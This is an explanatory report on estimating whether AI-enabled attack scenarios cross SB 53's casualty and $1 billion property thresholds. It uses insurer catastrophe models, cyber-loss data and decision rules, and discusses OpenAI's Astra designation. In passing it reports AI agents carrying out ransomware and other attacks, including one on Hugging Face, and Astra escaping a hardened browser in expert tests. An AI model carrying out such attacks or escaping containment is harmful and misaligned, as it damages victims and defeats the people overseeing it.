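*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is based on a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most experts expected such abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's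 account of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists on that test.

An assessor should be careful about replacing 0.3% with 1.5%, since the higher figure depends on several abilities and o3's result covered only one of them. But a baseline that assumes the test result is still years away is out of date.

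Both estimates concern epidemics and leave out smaller attacks, such as a chemical release with 60 casualties or an outbreak that health officials contain after 200 cases. So even if the estimates are accurate, they don't give the total chance of passing the threshold. To calculate that, the developer would have to separately estimate the chance of smaller attacks, including those that use chemicals or agents that don't spread from person to person.

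## Estimating dollar losses with insurers' disaster models

California's $1 billion threshold applies to property losses, so an attack can exceed it without hurting anyone. Insurers have long estimated losses on that scale with catastrophe models, computer programs they first used for hurricanes and earthquakes and now also use for cyberattacks. A developer can use much of the same method, but insurers built these models to estimate what they would have to pay, which can be far more or far less than the value of the property an attack destroys.

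### From a list of events to a loss curve

A catastrophe model has four parts:

1. **Events.** A catalogue of possible disasters, often thousands of them, each with a yearly probability.
2. **Exposure.** A record of the firms or buildings that each event could affect, with their size, location and, for cyberattacks, the software they use.
3. **Damage.** An estimate of how badly each one suffers, such as the share of a building destroyed or the number of days a firm is shut.
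4. **Financial loss.** The cost of that damage, and the part of it that insurance policies would cover.

Here is an illustrative catalogue with only four events. Each firm loses $20,000 for every day it is stopped.

| Event | Chance per year | Firms stopped | Days | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional outage | 10% | 5,000 | 1 | $100 million |
| Short national outage | 2% | 30,000 | 1 | $600 million |
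| Longer national outage | 1% | 30,000 | 2 | $1.2 billion |
| International outage | 0.3% | 100,000 | 5 | $10 billion |

To find the exceedance probability for any amount, the analyst adds up the chances of all the events that cost more. If we ignore years with two events, the annual chance of a loss is 0.3% above $5 billion, 1.3% above $1 billion, and 3.3% above $500 million. Plotting the probability for every amount gives an exceedance curve, from which an assessor can read the chance of passing the statutory threshold.

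Insurers usually read the curve the other way, starting from a probability and looking up the loss. A "1 in 200 year" loss is the smallest amount that has no more than a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any one year, which is $1.2 billion in this catalogue. Two such losses can occur less than 200 years apart, and the chance of at least one in ten years is about 5%. Hymans Robertson's *Under Pressure* (2025) explains that British insurers must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 stress over one year. That standard is meant to keep insurers solvent, and nothing in SB 53 indicates that a risk becomes "material" at the same probability.

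An assessor also has to check which curve a model has produced. An occurrence curve shows the largest event in a year, while an aggregate curve adds up all the year's events. Two short national outages in the same year would together cost $1.2 billion and pass the threshold on the aggregate curve, although neither would pass it alone. The occurrence curve is the right one for SB 53, which counts harm from a single incident.

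### One day or two

The two national outages in the catalogue affect the same 30,000 firms at the same daily cost of $20,000 per firm. A two-day outage costs 30,000 × 2 × $20,000, or $1.2 billion, and a one-day outage costs $600 million. The estimates differ only because of the assumed length of the outage, and the total reaches $1 billion after 40 hours.

The assumed length of outages also shifts the whole curve. If every outage in the catalogue lasted half as long, only the international one would still cost more than $1 billion, and the yearly chance of passing the threshold would fall from 1.3% to 0.3%. If every outage lasted twice as long, the chance would rise to 3.3%. Even after a developer has spent months measuring a model's hacking ability, the answer could therefore still depend on how quickly affected organizations restore their computers.

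The average daily cost can also mislead, because firms vary widely in size. Fifty large companies losing $20 million each would reach the same $1 billion total as 50,000 small ones losing $20,000 each. If a scenario could halt the largest firms' operations, it should list those firms separately.

### Scenarios with names

A full probabilistic model covers thousands of events, but insurers also study single disasters in detail. Lloyd's of London, a market where groups called syndicates insure large risks, sets a list of such disasters. According to its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, every syndicate must estimate its losses from the compulsory events, which include a Florida windstorm, a California earthquake, terrorism and cyber risks. Lloyd's adds up these estimates to see how much the whole market could lose.

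Syndicates must also keep these losses within limits. For syndicates with their own internal models, Lloyd's caps a scenario's loss before reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) at 80% of combined capital and expected profit, and the loss after reinsurance at 30%. A hypothetical syndicate with $500 million of combined capital and expected profit could lose up to $400 million before reinsurance and $150 million after.

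This method is quite similar to checking an AI scenario against a $1 billion threshold. Somebody specifies an event, everyone estimates the loss from it, and each estimate falls above or below the threshold. The method needs no probability, so a developer applying SB 53 would have to judge separately whether the risk is material. A single scenario also provides no information about the many similar events its author might have chosen instead.

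Modellers sometimes combine scenarios with event catalogues. *Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST*, by Lister, Lawrence and Ali, describes how the risk-modelling company Moody's reads a scenario, picks the most similar events in its catalogue and gives clients a list to run against their own policies. Moody's did this after the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, using a weighted selection of events. Replacing one scenario with a weighted set of events gives a range of losses, which shows how much the estimate depends on the scenario's details.

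### The Business Blackout study

The most detailed published example is *Business Blackout* (2015), which Lloyd's produced with the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, hackers spend months putting malicious software into the control rooms of American power stations. In July, the software makes 50 generators overload and burn out, and 93 million people across fifteen states and Washington, D.C., lose power. About half the area has electricity again within three days, but some places wait much longer.

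The study models three versions of a blackout, in which restoring 90% of the power takes two, three and four weeks. The last row of the table is the sum of the study's figures for insured damage to generators, spoilt commercial stock and household contents.

| | Two weeks | Three weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Average time without power | 3.8 days | 8.1 days | 13.8 days |
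| Direct cost of the power cut | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Loss of US output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Insurance claims | $21.4 billion | $40.0 billion | $71.1 billion |
| Insured damage to generators | $0.63 billion | $0.84 billion | $1.57 billion |
| All three kinds of insured property damage | $1.69 billion | $2.01 billion | $2.94 billion |

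The five-year figure comes from a model of the whole economy. The researchers assumed the blackout stopped all exports from the affected areas and halved consumption and labour productivity there. In the two-week version, 29.5% of the US population was without power for an average of 3.78 days out of a 91-day quarter, so national consumption fell by 29.5% × 3.78/91 × 50%, or about 0.61%. They put these shocks into the model and added up the difference between the resulting output and output without an attack.

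The amounts in the two-week column describe the same attack but differ by a factor of almost 400. The loss of output is 243 times the statutory threshold, while the insured damage to generators is below it. Adding policy deductibles hardly changes that, since the study assumes at most $1 million per generator, or $50 million in all. The scenario passes $1 billion of property damage only if spoilt food in commercial cold stores and household fridges and freezers is counted.

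Longer outages raise economic losses much more than property losses. The hackers damage the same number of generators in the two-week and three-week versions, but the longer blackout more than doubles the loss of output. Property damage rises by only 19%, and most of that increase comes from the researchers' assumption that each generator was more badly damaged. If the legal threshold counts only property damage, carefully estimating what broke may matter more than estimating how long the outage lasted.

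The property total is probably too low, since it leaves out uninsured belongings and does not separately count the looting and arson that the study describes. Even if the attack fell short of the dollar threshold, it might pass the casualty threshold. In the study, a chemical plant loses power and contaminates the local water supply, and 10,000 people need treatment for moderate to serious symptoms. If even 1% of them were seriously injured, and a court treated the poisoning as part of the same incident, the attack would pass the casualty threshold.

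### Later scenarios

In 2023 Lloyd's and Cambridge published nine "systemic risk" scenarios, covering shocks that spread through the world economy. One was a cyberattack on a major payments system. Lloyd's estimated its effect on economic output in 107 countries at three levels of severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the five-year loss ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, and the headline figure of $3.5 trillion was a weighted average of the three estimates. Since that average is close to the lowest estimate, the most severe level can have had a weight of at most about 9%.

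According to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, the researchers put the chance of the attack at roughly 3.3%, or one in 30 years. The $3.5 trillion is lost output, not property damage, so it doesn't show that the attack would cross a $1 billion threshold. Shops and factories would lose many sales if an attack stopped payments for weeks, but it might not damage any machinery. An assessor can't estimate the property damage with the ratio from *Business Blackout*, where insured property damage was about 0.7% of lost output, because the attack in that report burned out generators and let food rot.

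In the newest large exercise, in May 2026, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, put general insurers through a simulated crisis that developed over about three weeks. *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise* (Lister, 2026) lists a hurricane, an earthquake, a British windstorm, a market downturn and a cyberattack on a supply chain. According to the risk-modelling firm CyberCube (2026), the cyberattack involved criminals spreading ransomware among manufacturers through a compromised software update. CyberCube told clients that the main uncertainties were how long the outage would last, how severe it would be and what their policies covered.

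The 25 major insurers tested by the PRA kept the capital they needed, but only by relying heavily on reinsurance and support from their parent groups, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the PRA also found weaknesses in cyber data. The capital finding concerns insurers' balance sheets, so an AI developer can't take it as evidence that such an attack would do little damage.

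Neither Moody's nor CyberCube describes the attack as AI-driven. In October the Bank of England was considering a separate stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Supervisors don't seem to have published a dollar total for an AI-driven attack yet, so a developer has to adapt a conventional scenario, perhaps by assuming that an AI agent does the criminals' work.

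### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost

Two real events give some idea of how plausible the scenarios are. In June 2017, Russian military hackers corrupted an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware, NotPetya, spread far beyond Ukraine and wiped computers at companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that Microsoft estimated had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The CrowdStrike outage shows what a sudden, widespread failure can cost, but it was an accident, so an equivalent AI incident might not involve any of the conduct listed in SB 53.

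The best-known figure for NotPetya's damage is more than $10 billion, a White House assessment that former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired*. PCS, a company that collects insurance loss data, put the insured losses at roughly $3 billion. Parametrix, which insures against outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft, and that insurance would cover 10–20% of that. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated the insured loss worldwide.

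| Event | Estimate by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | White House | Total damage worldwide | More than $10 billion |
| NotPetya | PCS | Insured losses | About $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike | Parametrix | Direct losses of the Fortune 500, except Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| CrowdStrike | Parametrix | Insured part of those losses | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CrowdStrike | Guy Carpenter | Insured losses worldwide | $300 million to $1 billion |

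Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Parametrix's $5.4 billion excludes small firms, hospitals outside the Fortune 500 and every company abroad, so the worldwide loss was probably larger. But Guy Carpenter's estimate of a single, fairly narrow quantity still ranges from $300 million to $1 billion. The White House figure for NotPetya is the hardest to check, because officials never published a full calculation.

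The company accounts are more solid, and they suggest that little of the loss may have been property damage. Delta Air Lines estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused about $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, partly offset by lower fuel costs. Those losses came from cancelled flights rather than damaged aircraft. NotPetya is a stronger candidate for meeting the threshold because it destroyed data. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property insurance policies that covered the corruption of data and software. If a court applying SB 53 treated data as property, Merck's losses alone might come close to the threshold, though its claim also included business interruption. SB 53 doesn't adopt the wording of Merck's policies, however, and a California court could decide that data isn't property.

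### Economic, insured and property losses

An assessor who finds a published total has to know which of three amounts it measures. Economic loss is the broadest and includes lost sales and production. Insured loss is the part insurers pay. Property loss is the value of what the attack damaged, destroyed or took, and is closest to California's wording, "damage to, or loss of, property".

Insured loss is smaller than economic loss because many firms are uninsured, and policies have waiting periods, deductibles and upper limits. Suppose 12,000 of the 30,000 firms in the illustrative outage have insurance that starts paying after half a day. In a two-day outage, each receives $30,000 for the remaining day and a half, so insurers pay $360 million of the $1.2 billion loss, or 30%. In a one-day outage, they pay $120 million of the $600 million loss, or 20%. Because this share varies with the length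 of the outage, an analyst can't estimate economic loss by multiplying insured loss by a fixed number.

For very large attacks, insurance may cover even less. Insurers worldwide collected about $9.2 billion in cyber premiums in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023), and Lloyd's said the market would cover only a small portion of the losses from its payments scenario. Most cyber policies now exclude state-sponsored attacks, as the law firm Stewarts explains in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Insurers might therefore pay very little for a state-directed attack that would have cost them billions if criminals had carried it out.

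AI may widen the gap between insured losses and total damage, because a change in policy wording can alter the insured total without altering the damage. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that the standard US general-liability form has allowed insurers to exclude harm from generative AI since January 2026. Stewarts finds that similar exclusions are not yet common in cyber policies, which normally pay the victim of a break-in whether the intruder was a person or a program. Insurance Times reports that the Lloyd's market is working on clearer wording for cyber cover.

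Insured loss can exceed the loss that counts under the statute. In the two-week blackout, insurers pay $21.4 billion, more than 12 times the insured property damage. Most of the rest is for interrupted business and legal liability. About $750 million is for claims against company directors after share prices fall, and the federal FRONTIER Act would expressly exclude lost equity value. Insured losses can therefore total more than $1 billion even when property losses do not.

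Lost sales can also overstate economic harm, because a customer who can't buy a car on Tuesday may buy one on Thursday. The safest approach for a threshold assessment is to list destroyed equipment, destroyed data, stolen money, extra expenses and lost sales separately. Suppose that a quarter of the $1.2 billion loss from the two-day outage was for ruined equipment and the rest was lost sales. The property loss would be $300 million. A developer would need to report both figures, because a narrow reading of the law would count only the $300 million and a broad one might count the full $1.2 billion.

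### Models without an AI catastrophe to fit

Commercial models often produce different loss estimates even for conventional cyberattacks. Guy Carpenter reported in 2023 that leading models' estimates of the 1-in-200-year insured loss for the cyber market ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. Hurricane models' estimates also differ, but modelers can compare them with many decades of storms.

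Even less evidence is available for AI. Insurers have relatively little claims data on AI-driven losses, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, and the attacks that AI companies' own agents carried out in 2026 caused no reported damage. The security firm Sysdig reported in July that an AI agent had carried out a ransomware attack from start to finish, destroying one production database. Sysdig believed it was the first such attack.

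There are more reports of smaller attacks. According to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*, clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. A Marsh executive attributed a significant number of them to AI and said organisations were taking longer to contain attacks, which matters because modelled losses depend heavily on how long an outage lasts. But two fortnights are a small sample, Marsh sells advice on this risk, and a count of incidents doesn't show how large the worst of them could become.

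The size of the worst losses depends on whether many firms are hit together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the attacks are independent, about ten firms are hit in a typical year, and a total loss above $1 billion, which would take 101 firms, is almost impossible. If all 1,000 share one weakness, so that an attack hits either everyone or nobody, there is a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases. Artzt and deVadoss argue that AI agents push towards the second case, because an agent can cheaply repeat one attack against thousands of targets with the same flaw. Insurers can't tell from past claims how far that will go, since most come from a period when each serious attack needed skilled people.

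Modellers have reasonable replies to some of these criticisms. Lloyd's says *Business Blackout* is meant to test insurers' assumptions and find policies on which they might unexpectedly have to pay, and explicitly says the scenario is not a prediction. Lloyd's also argues that insurers should assess cyber risk by studying the technology, because old claims don't reflect current threats. It adds that attacks have physical and practical limits. Its researchers counted 676 large generators in the region and assumed that only 10% were vulnerable in the two milder versions of the scenario. An AI scenario with a similar count of exposed machines would be much easier to challenge than one that simply assumed a national blackout.

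They have also tried to make the models easier to inspect. Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re's *Triple threat* (2024) describes a shared model of losses from malicious software, designed partly to be simple and transparent. Lister and colleagues say that Moody's publishes each cyber estimate with its limits, and that it may change its choice of events as it gets more information.

These replies are a strong defence of how insurers use the models. An insurer whose loss might be $15 billion or $33 billion knows to buy more reinsurance, and it can correct the estimate when it renews its policies a year later. A developer comparing a scenario with a $1 billion threshold can't tolerate as much error, because estimates that run from $600 million to $1.2 billion don't settle whether the scenario crosses it. The developer can still use the models' structure and their counts of exposed firms, but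 it should replace the insurers' totals with its own estimate of property damage and state how long an outage it assumed.

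## Deciding when the estimate falls on both sides of the threshold

Most honest estimates for an AI scenario are ranges that include values both below and above the statutory threshold. An outage might cost from $600 million to $1.2 billion, and an attack might hurt between three and 300 people. The assessor needs a rule for deciding whether such a range meets the threshold, and sensible rules can lead to opposite answers for the same estimate.

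### How more ignorance moves the average

The illustrative chemical attack had a median of 15 casualties and a log standard deviation of 1.5, which gave a mean of about 46 and a 21% chance of more than 50 casualties. Suppose the analysts decide they were overconfident, so they keep the median at 15 but raise the log standard deviation to 2. The mean becomes 15 × e^(2²/2), or about 111. The threshold is now ln(50/15)/2, or 0.60, standard deviations above the median on the log scale, so the chance of more than 50 casualties is about 27%.

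The analysts are less sure of their estimate but have learned nothing new about the attack. The mean has still risen from just below the threshold to more than twice it, because of the rare, very large tolls. The chance of more than 500 casualties has also risen, from about 1% to 4%, which an assessor who looked only at the threshold of 50 would miss.

Widening the range can also lower the chance of passing the threshold. If the median were 100 casualties, the same change would reduce the chance from 68% to 64%. If the analysts kept the mean at 46 and let the median fall to about six, the chance would drop from 21% to 15%. Anyone who widens a range should therefore state whether the median or the mean stayed the same.

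### The rules side by side

The table applies the main candidate rules to both versions of the estimate. All the probabilities assume that the attack happens.

| Rule | Treat the threshold as crossed if | Log standard deviation 1.5 | Log standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (median) | The median is above 50 | No: 15 | No: 15 |
| Best estimate (mean) | The mean is above 50 | No: 46 | Yes: 111 |
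| Set percentile | The 95th percentile is above 50 | Yes: 177 | Yes: about 400 |
| Crossed unless ruled out | The chance of more than 50 is at least 1% | Yes: 21% | Yes: 27% |
| Cost ratio of 1 to 3 | The chance of more than 50 is above 25% | No: 21% | Yes: 27% |
| Cost ratio of 1 to 9 | The chance of more than 50 is above 10% | Yes: 21% | Yes: 27% |

A best estimate is easy to explain and contains no hidden caution. Slides from the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommend using one for rocket flights, with a limit on expected casualties per mission. But "best" can mean several things. In the narrower version of the chemical attack, the most likely toll is about two casualties, the median is 15 and the mean is 46. The median is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because a developer using it would ignore a 49% chance of crossing the threshold.

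Using a high percentile accounts for severe outcomes, but analysts can easily make the mistake of applying it to each input. Suppose the casualty figure is the product of four independent factors, each with a log standard deviation of 0.75, which together give the original 1.5. If the analysts enter the 95th percentile for every factor, they get about 2,090 casualties, whereas the 95th percentile of the product is 177. Only about one attack in 2,000 would be that bad. They should combine the full distributions of the factors and take the percentile of the result.

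### What launch regulators count as "reasonably expected"

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American rocket launches, has used a percentile rule for years. It decides how much insurance a launch company needs by calculating the "maximum probable loss", the largest dollar loss from injury or property damage that it can reasonably expect from the launch. Under the definition in eCFR, a loss to third parties is reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. For government property and personnel, the cut-off in a 2008 edition of the FAA rules is one in 100,000.

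Few people would describe a one-in-ten-million event as reasonably expected. The FAA rule shows that a regulator can define a vague phrase precisely, and far more strictly than the words suggest. No regulator has precisely defined "foreseeable and material" in SB 53.

Such extreme cut-offs depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If an assessor applied the one-in-ten-million cut-off to the chemical attack, which has a 2% yearly chance, the maximum probable loss would be about 11,300 casualties. With the wider curve it would be about 103,000, far more than any building holds. After setting the percentile, the assessor must still choose how to calculate the loss. The FAA's *CSLCA Section102 Report to Congress* (2021) records the Government Accountability Office's recommendation that the FAA periodically reassess its method.

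The FAA uses a different test to decide whether a rocket may fly. An older launch rule, reproduced by LegalFix, capped the total risk to the public at 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. The current rule, in the eCFR, keeps that limit for most of the public. A launch with either a one-in-10,000 chance of hurting one person or a one-in-five-million chance of hurting 500 would just meet the limit.

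This test works because the limit is so low. The chemical attack has an expected toll of about 0.9 casualties a year, which is far below 50 but more than 9,000 times the FAA's limit for a single launch. A legislature could judge AI models by expected casualties, but it would need a limit much smaller than 50. The FAA also doesn't rely on the average alone. *AC 450.101 1B*, its guidance, covers a separate duty to evaluate possible high-consequence events in areas the operator doesn't control.

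### Weighing false alarms against missed catastrophes

When an estimate falls on both sides of the threshold, a developer can make two mistakes. It can take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, with a loss of C1, or fail to take precautions that would have prevented a catastrophe, with a loss of C2. If p is the probability of exceeding the threshold, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C1 from taking precautions and p × C2 from not taking them. Taking precautions has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C1/(C1 + C2).

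If a missed catastrophe is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The developer should act on the wider estimate of 27% but not on the original 21%. If a missed catastrophe is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10% and the developer should act on both estimates.

People who use one of the other rules are also weighing a missed catastrophe against a false alarm, whether or not they mean to, and the formula shows the ratio they are using. Comparing the median with the threshold is the same as using a 50% cut-off, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Using the 95th percentile implies that a missed catastrophe is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that waits until it has brought the chance below 1% is treating a missed catastrophe as 99 times as bad.

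A decision about a year's precautions should use the yearly chance, which is about 0.42%. At that chance, acting is worthwhile only if a missed catastrophe costs more than about 236 times as much as a false alarm. Attacks that pass the threshold cause about 166 casualties on average in this example. If we count each casualty as a loss of $12 million, another illustrative figure, a missed catastrophe costs about $2 billion, so it would be worth spending up to about $8 million a year to prevent it. That might pay for a better filter, but it would not justify delaying a major product for six months.

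These calculations assume the precaution always works, and one that stopped only half the attacks would be worth half as much. Using a single value for C2 also counts 51 casualties and 5,000 as equally bad, so an assessor should use the average loss, calculated as above, not the loss from an attack that barely passes the threshold.

A developer can easily manipulate the ratio by choosing which losses to count. A company that ignored other people's losses would set the cut-off too high. A developer should therefore fix and publish the ratio before it sees the estimate. The ratio helps the developer decide what to do about a risk but, like a model's benefits, doesn't affect whether the risk meets SB 53's definition.

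### Treating the threshold as crossed until someone rules it out

A more cautious rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to comply with SB 53, reports that the company has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

The rule suits a new technology, where missing evidence often means only that nobody has run the right test. It also gives the developer, which controls the model, a reason to run that test. But it can become a worst-case rule in practice, since almost nothing is strictly impossible. OpenAI's framework treats the results of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do in actual use, because better tools and prompting may improve its performance. If every result is only a lower bound, a model's failure on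 a test cannot by itself rule out a dangerous ability.

The developer therefore has to define "ruled out". Suppose a model fails a task 20 times in a row. A model with a true success rate of 14% would do that about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the ability is absent. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, testers would need 299 straight failures, and the result would still apply only to the tools and prompts they used.

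A milder version adds a margin that is larger when the evidence is weaker, as in a template safety framework from METR (2025). For example, a developer might strengthen its safeguards when a model is most of the way to a capability threshold, and do so earlier if its tests are new or few.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the "cannot rule out" rule in August 2026 when assessing whether Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's Critical level for hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

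Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews a model's test results. It can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before the group decides.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. It based this on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. The company tightened security around Astra, extended its monitoring and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

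Over the next 25 days, OpenAI collected the evidence that settled the question, described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and used two unknown flaws in the process. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

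In this case the cautious answer turned out to be right, and the security measures were already in place when the proof arrived. But one success doesn't show how often the rule produces false alarms. The designation establishes that Astra has an ability, but someone would still have to estimate whether using it could cause $1 billion in property damage in one incident.

OpenAI let activities on Astra continue if they met the new requirements, so treating a threshold as crossed did not mean treating every use of the model as equally dangerous. Even so, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many workloads were still paused on 18 August and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It had also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. These last two measures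 were not due only to the Astra decision, because the company was also responding to its models' attack on Hugging Face in July.

After release, false alarms also affect users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may block legitimate activity as misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of the people blocked will be defenders trying to fix flaws, so a false alarm can leave systems less secure.

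The biological tests on the same model produced a less certain result. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated Astra as High, the level below Critical, as a precaution. Astra exceeded the company's marks on two of four tests, and on a third it did so only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. It scored 63% on that test against a mark of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions, and counting those as correct raised the score to 90%. The model's real ability could be anywhere between the two figures, and OpenAI used the higher one.

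OpenAI adds that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion, so this could still be a false alarm. The company was less cautious about whether Astra had reached Critical in biology. It concluded that the model had not, because Astra scored below the cutoffs on all four current tests for that level. But OpenAI describes several of those cutoffs as preliminary and difficult to set, and the tests can rule out an ability only as reliably as the cutoffs were chosen.

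### Ten small risks together

A developer that judges scenarios one at a time can dismiss every one of them and still face a substantial total risk. Suppose it has ten independent scenarios, each with a 0.42% yearly chance of passing the threshold. The chance that none of them does is 0.9958^10, or about 95.9%, so the chance that at least one does is about 4.1%. If the developer's cut-off is 1% a year, each scenario looks acceptable, but the total risk is about four times the cut-off.

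The same arithmetic would let a developer avoid the cut-off by splitting one scenario into ten narrower ones, such as one for each type of building, so that each fell below it. The simplest remedy is to set the cut-off for the model as a whole and check that the list of scenarios doesn't include the same attack twice.

Combining the scenarios doesn't conflict with SB 53's single-incident requirement, because the assessor combines their probabilities, not their casualties.

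But scenarios are rarely independent. Suppose all ten depend on attackers getting around the same safeguard, and there is a 10% chance that they can. If they can, each scenario has a 4.2% chance of passing the threshold; otherwise none does. Each scenario's overall chance is still 0.42%, but the chance that at least one passes falls slightly, to about 3.5%. If the safeguard fails, that chance is about 35%. The developer would learn more from testing the safeguard than from refining any of the ten casualty estimates.

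### Curves that tolerate fewer large disasters

Safety regulators in some countries avoid a single threshold by setting how often they will tolerate an accident according to how many people it kills. They plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, which engineers call a societal-risk curve, and compare it with a line showing the highest frequency they will tolerate for each N.

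The traditional Dutch guideline for a hazardous industrial site allows accidents that kill N or more people at a frequency of up to 0.001/N² a year, starting at ten deaths. The allowed frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, from once in 100,000 years for ten or more deaths to once in ten million for 100 or more. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out a much looser limit in its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It proposed treating an accident that killed 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency was above one in 5,000 a year.

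At 50 deaths, the Dutch formula gives one in 2.5 million, which is 500 times as strict as the British figure. The gap partly reflects different purposes. Dutch authorities could depart from their guideline if they gave reasons. The British figure marks the point where a risk becomes unacceptable in almost any circumstances, and companies whose risk is below it must still reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

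The chemical attack's yearly chance of 0.42% is 21 times the British limit, but the comparison is unfair because SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If one casualty in three dies, more than 50 deaths requires more than 150 casualties, which has a chance of about 0.12% a year, still six times the limit. A factory and an AI model are also very different sources of risk. Engineers can often estimate how frequently valves and tanks fail, whereas the 2% chance of an attack was an assumption. The British figure is still a useful guide to what "material" might mean, because a safety regulator chose it for accidents with the same number of victims.

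Unlike a single threshold, a sloping line reflects how far the harm exceeds 50 casualties. A developer could voluntarily adopt such a line by tolerating a lower probability of 500 casualties than of 50. The developer would then notice the jump from 1% to 4% that the wider estimate produced.

### When more evidence is worth the delay

More evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. A missed catastrophe is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the analysts treat the scenario as passing the threshold if the chance that it does is above 25%. Suppose their 21% estimate is the average of two possibilities they think equally likely: the attack is harder than it looks and the chance is 5%, or it is easier and the chance is 37%. A test that showed which is true could change their decision, because 37% is above the cut-off.

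Without the test, the developer doesn't act, and its expected loss is 21% × 3 = 0.63 times the loss from a false alarm. With the test, it acts only if the result is 37%. Its expected loss is 63% × 1 = 0.63 if the result is 37% and 5% × 3 = 0.15 if the result is 5%, for an average of 0.39. The test reduces the expected loss by 0.24, so it is worth running if the combined loss from testing and delay is less than about a quarter of the loss from a false alarm.

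If missing a catastrophe is 24 times as bad as acting unnecessarily, the cut-off is 4%. The developer should then act whether the true figure is 5% or 37%, so a test to distinguish between them has no value for this decision. Tests also can't resolve some of the uncertainty. Researchers can find out how much a model helps with a difficult step, but not how crowded a building will be on the day of an attack.

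The consequences of waiting depend on whether the developer restricts the model in the meantime. If the model is already on sale, people remain exposed to its risks during a month of tests. If the developer first restricts the model, as OpenAI did with Astra, the main losses from the delay are money and useful work. Restricting first is usually better, particularly when a developer can lift the restrictions easily but can't recall a released model.

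The developer should also decide beforehand when to stop testing. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test. If the developer runs five independent tests and relies on whichever result it likes best, the model has a 67% chance of passing. Publishing every result, with a date for the final decision, makes it harder to pick results this way.

### When assessors disagree

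Suppose three assessors put the chance of passing the threshold at 12%, 21% and 35%. Their average is about 23%. With a cut-off of 10%, all three would act, so their disagreement doesn't matter. With a cut-off of 25%, the average is too low for action, but one assessor would act. A developer that published only the average would hide how close the decision was.

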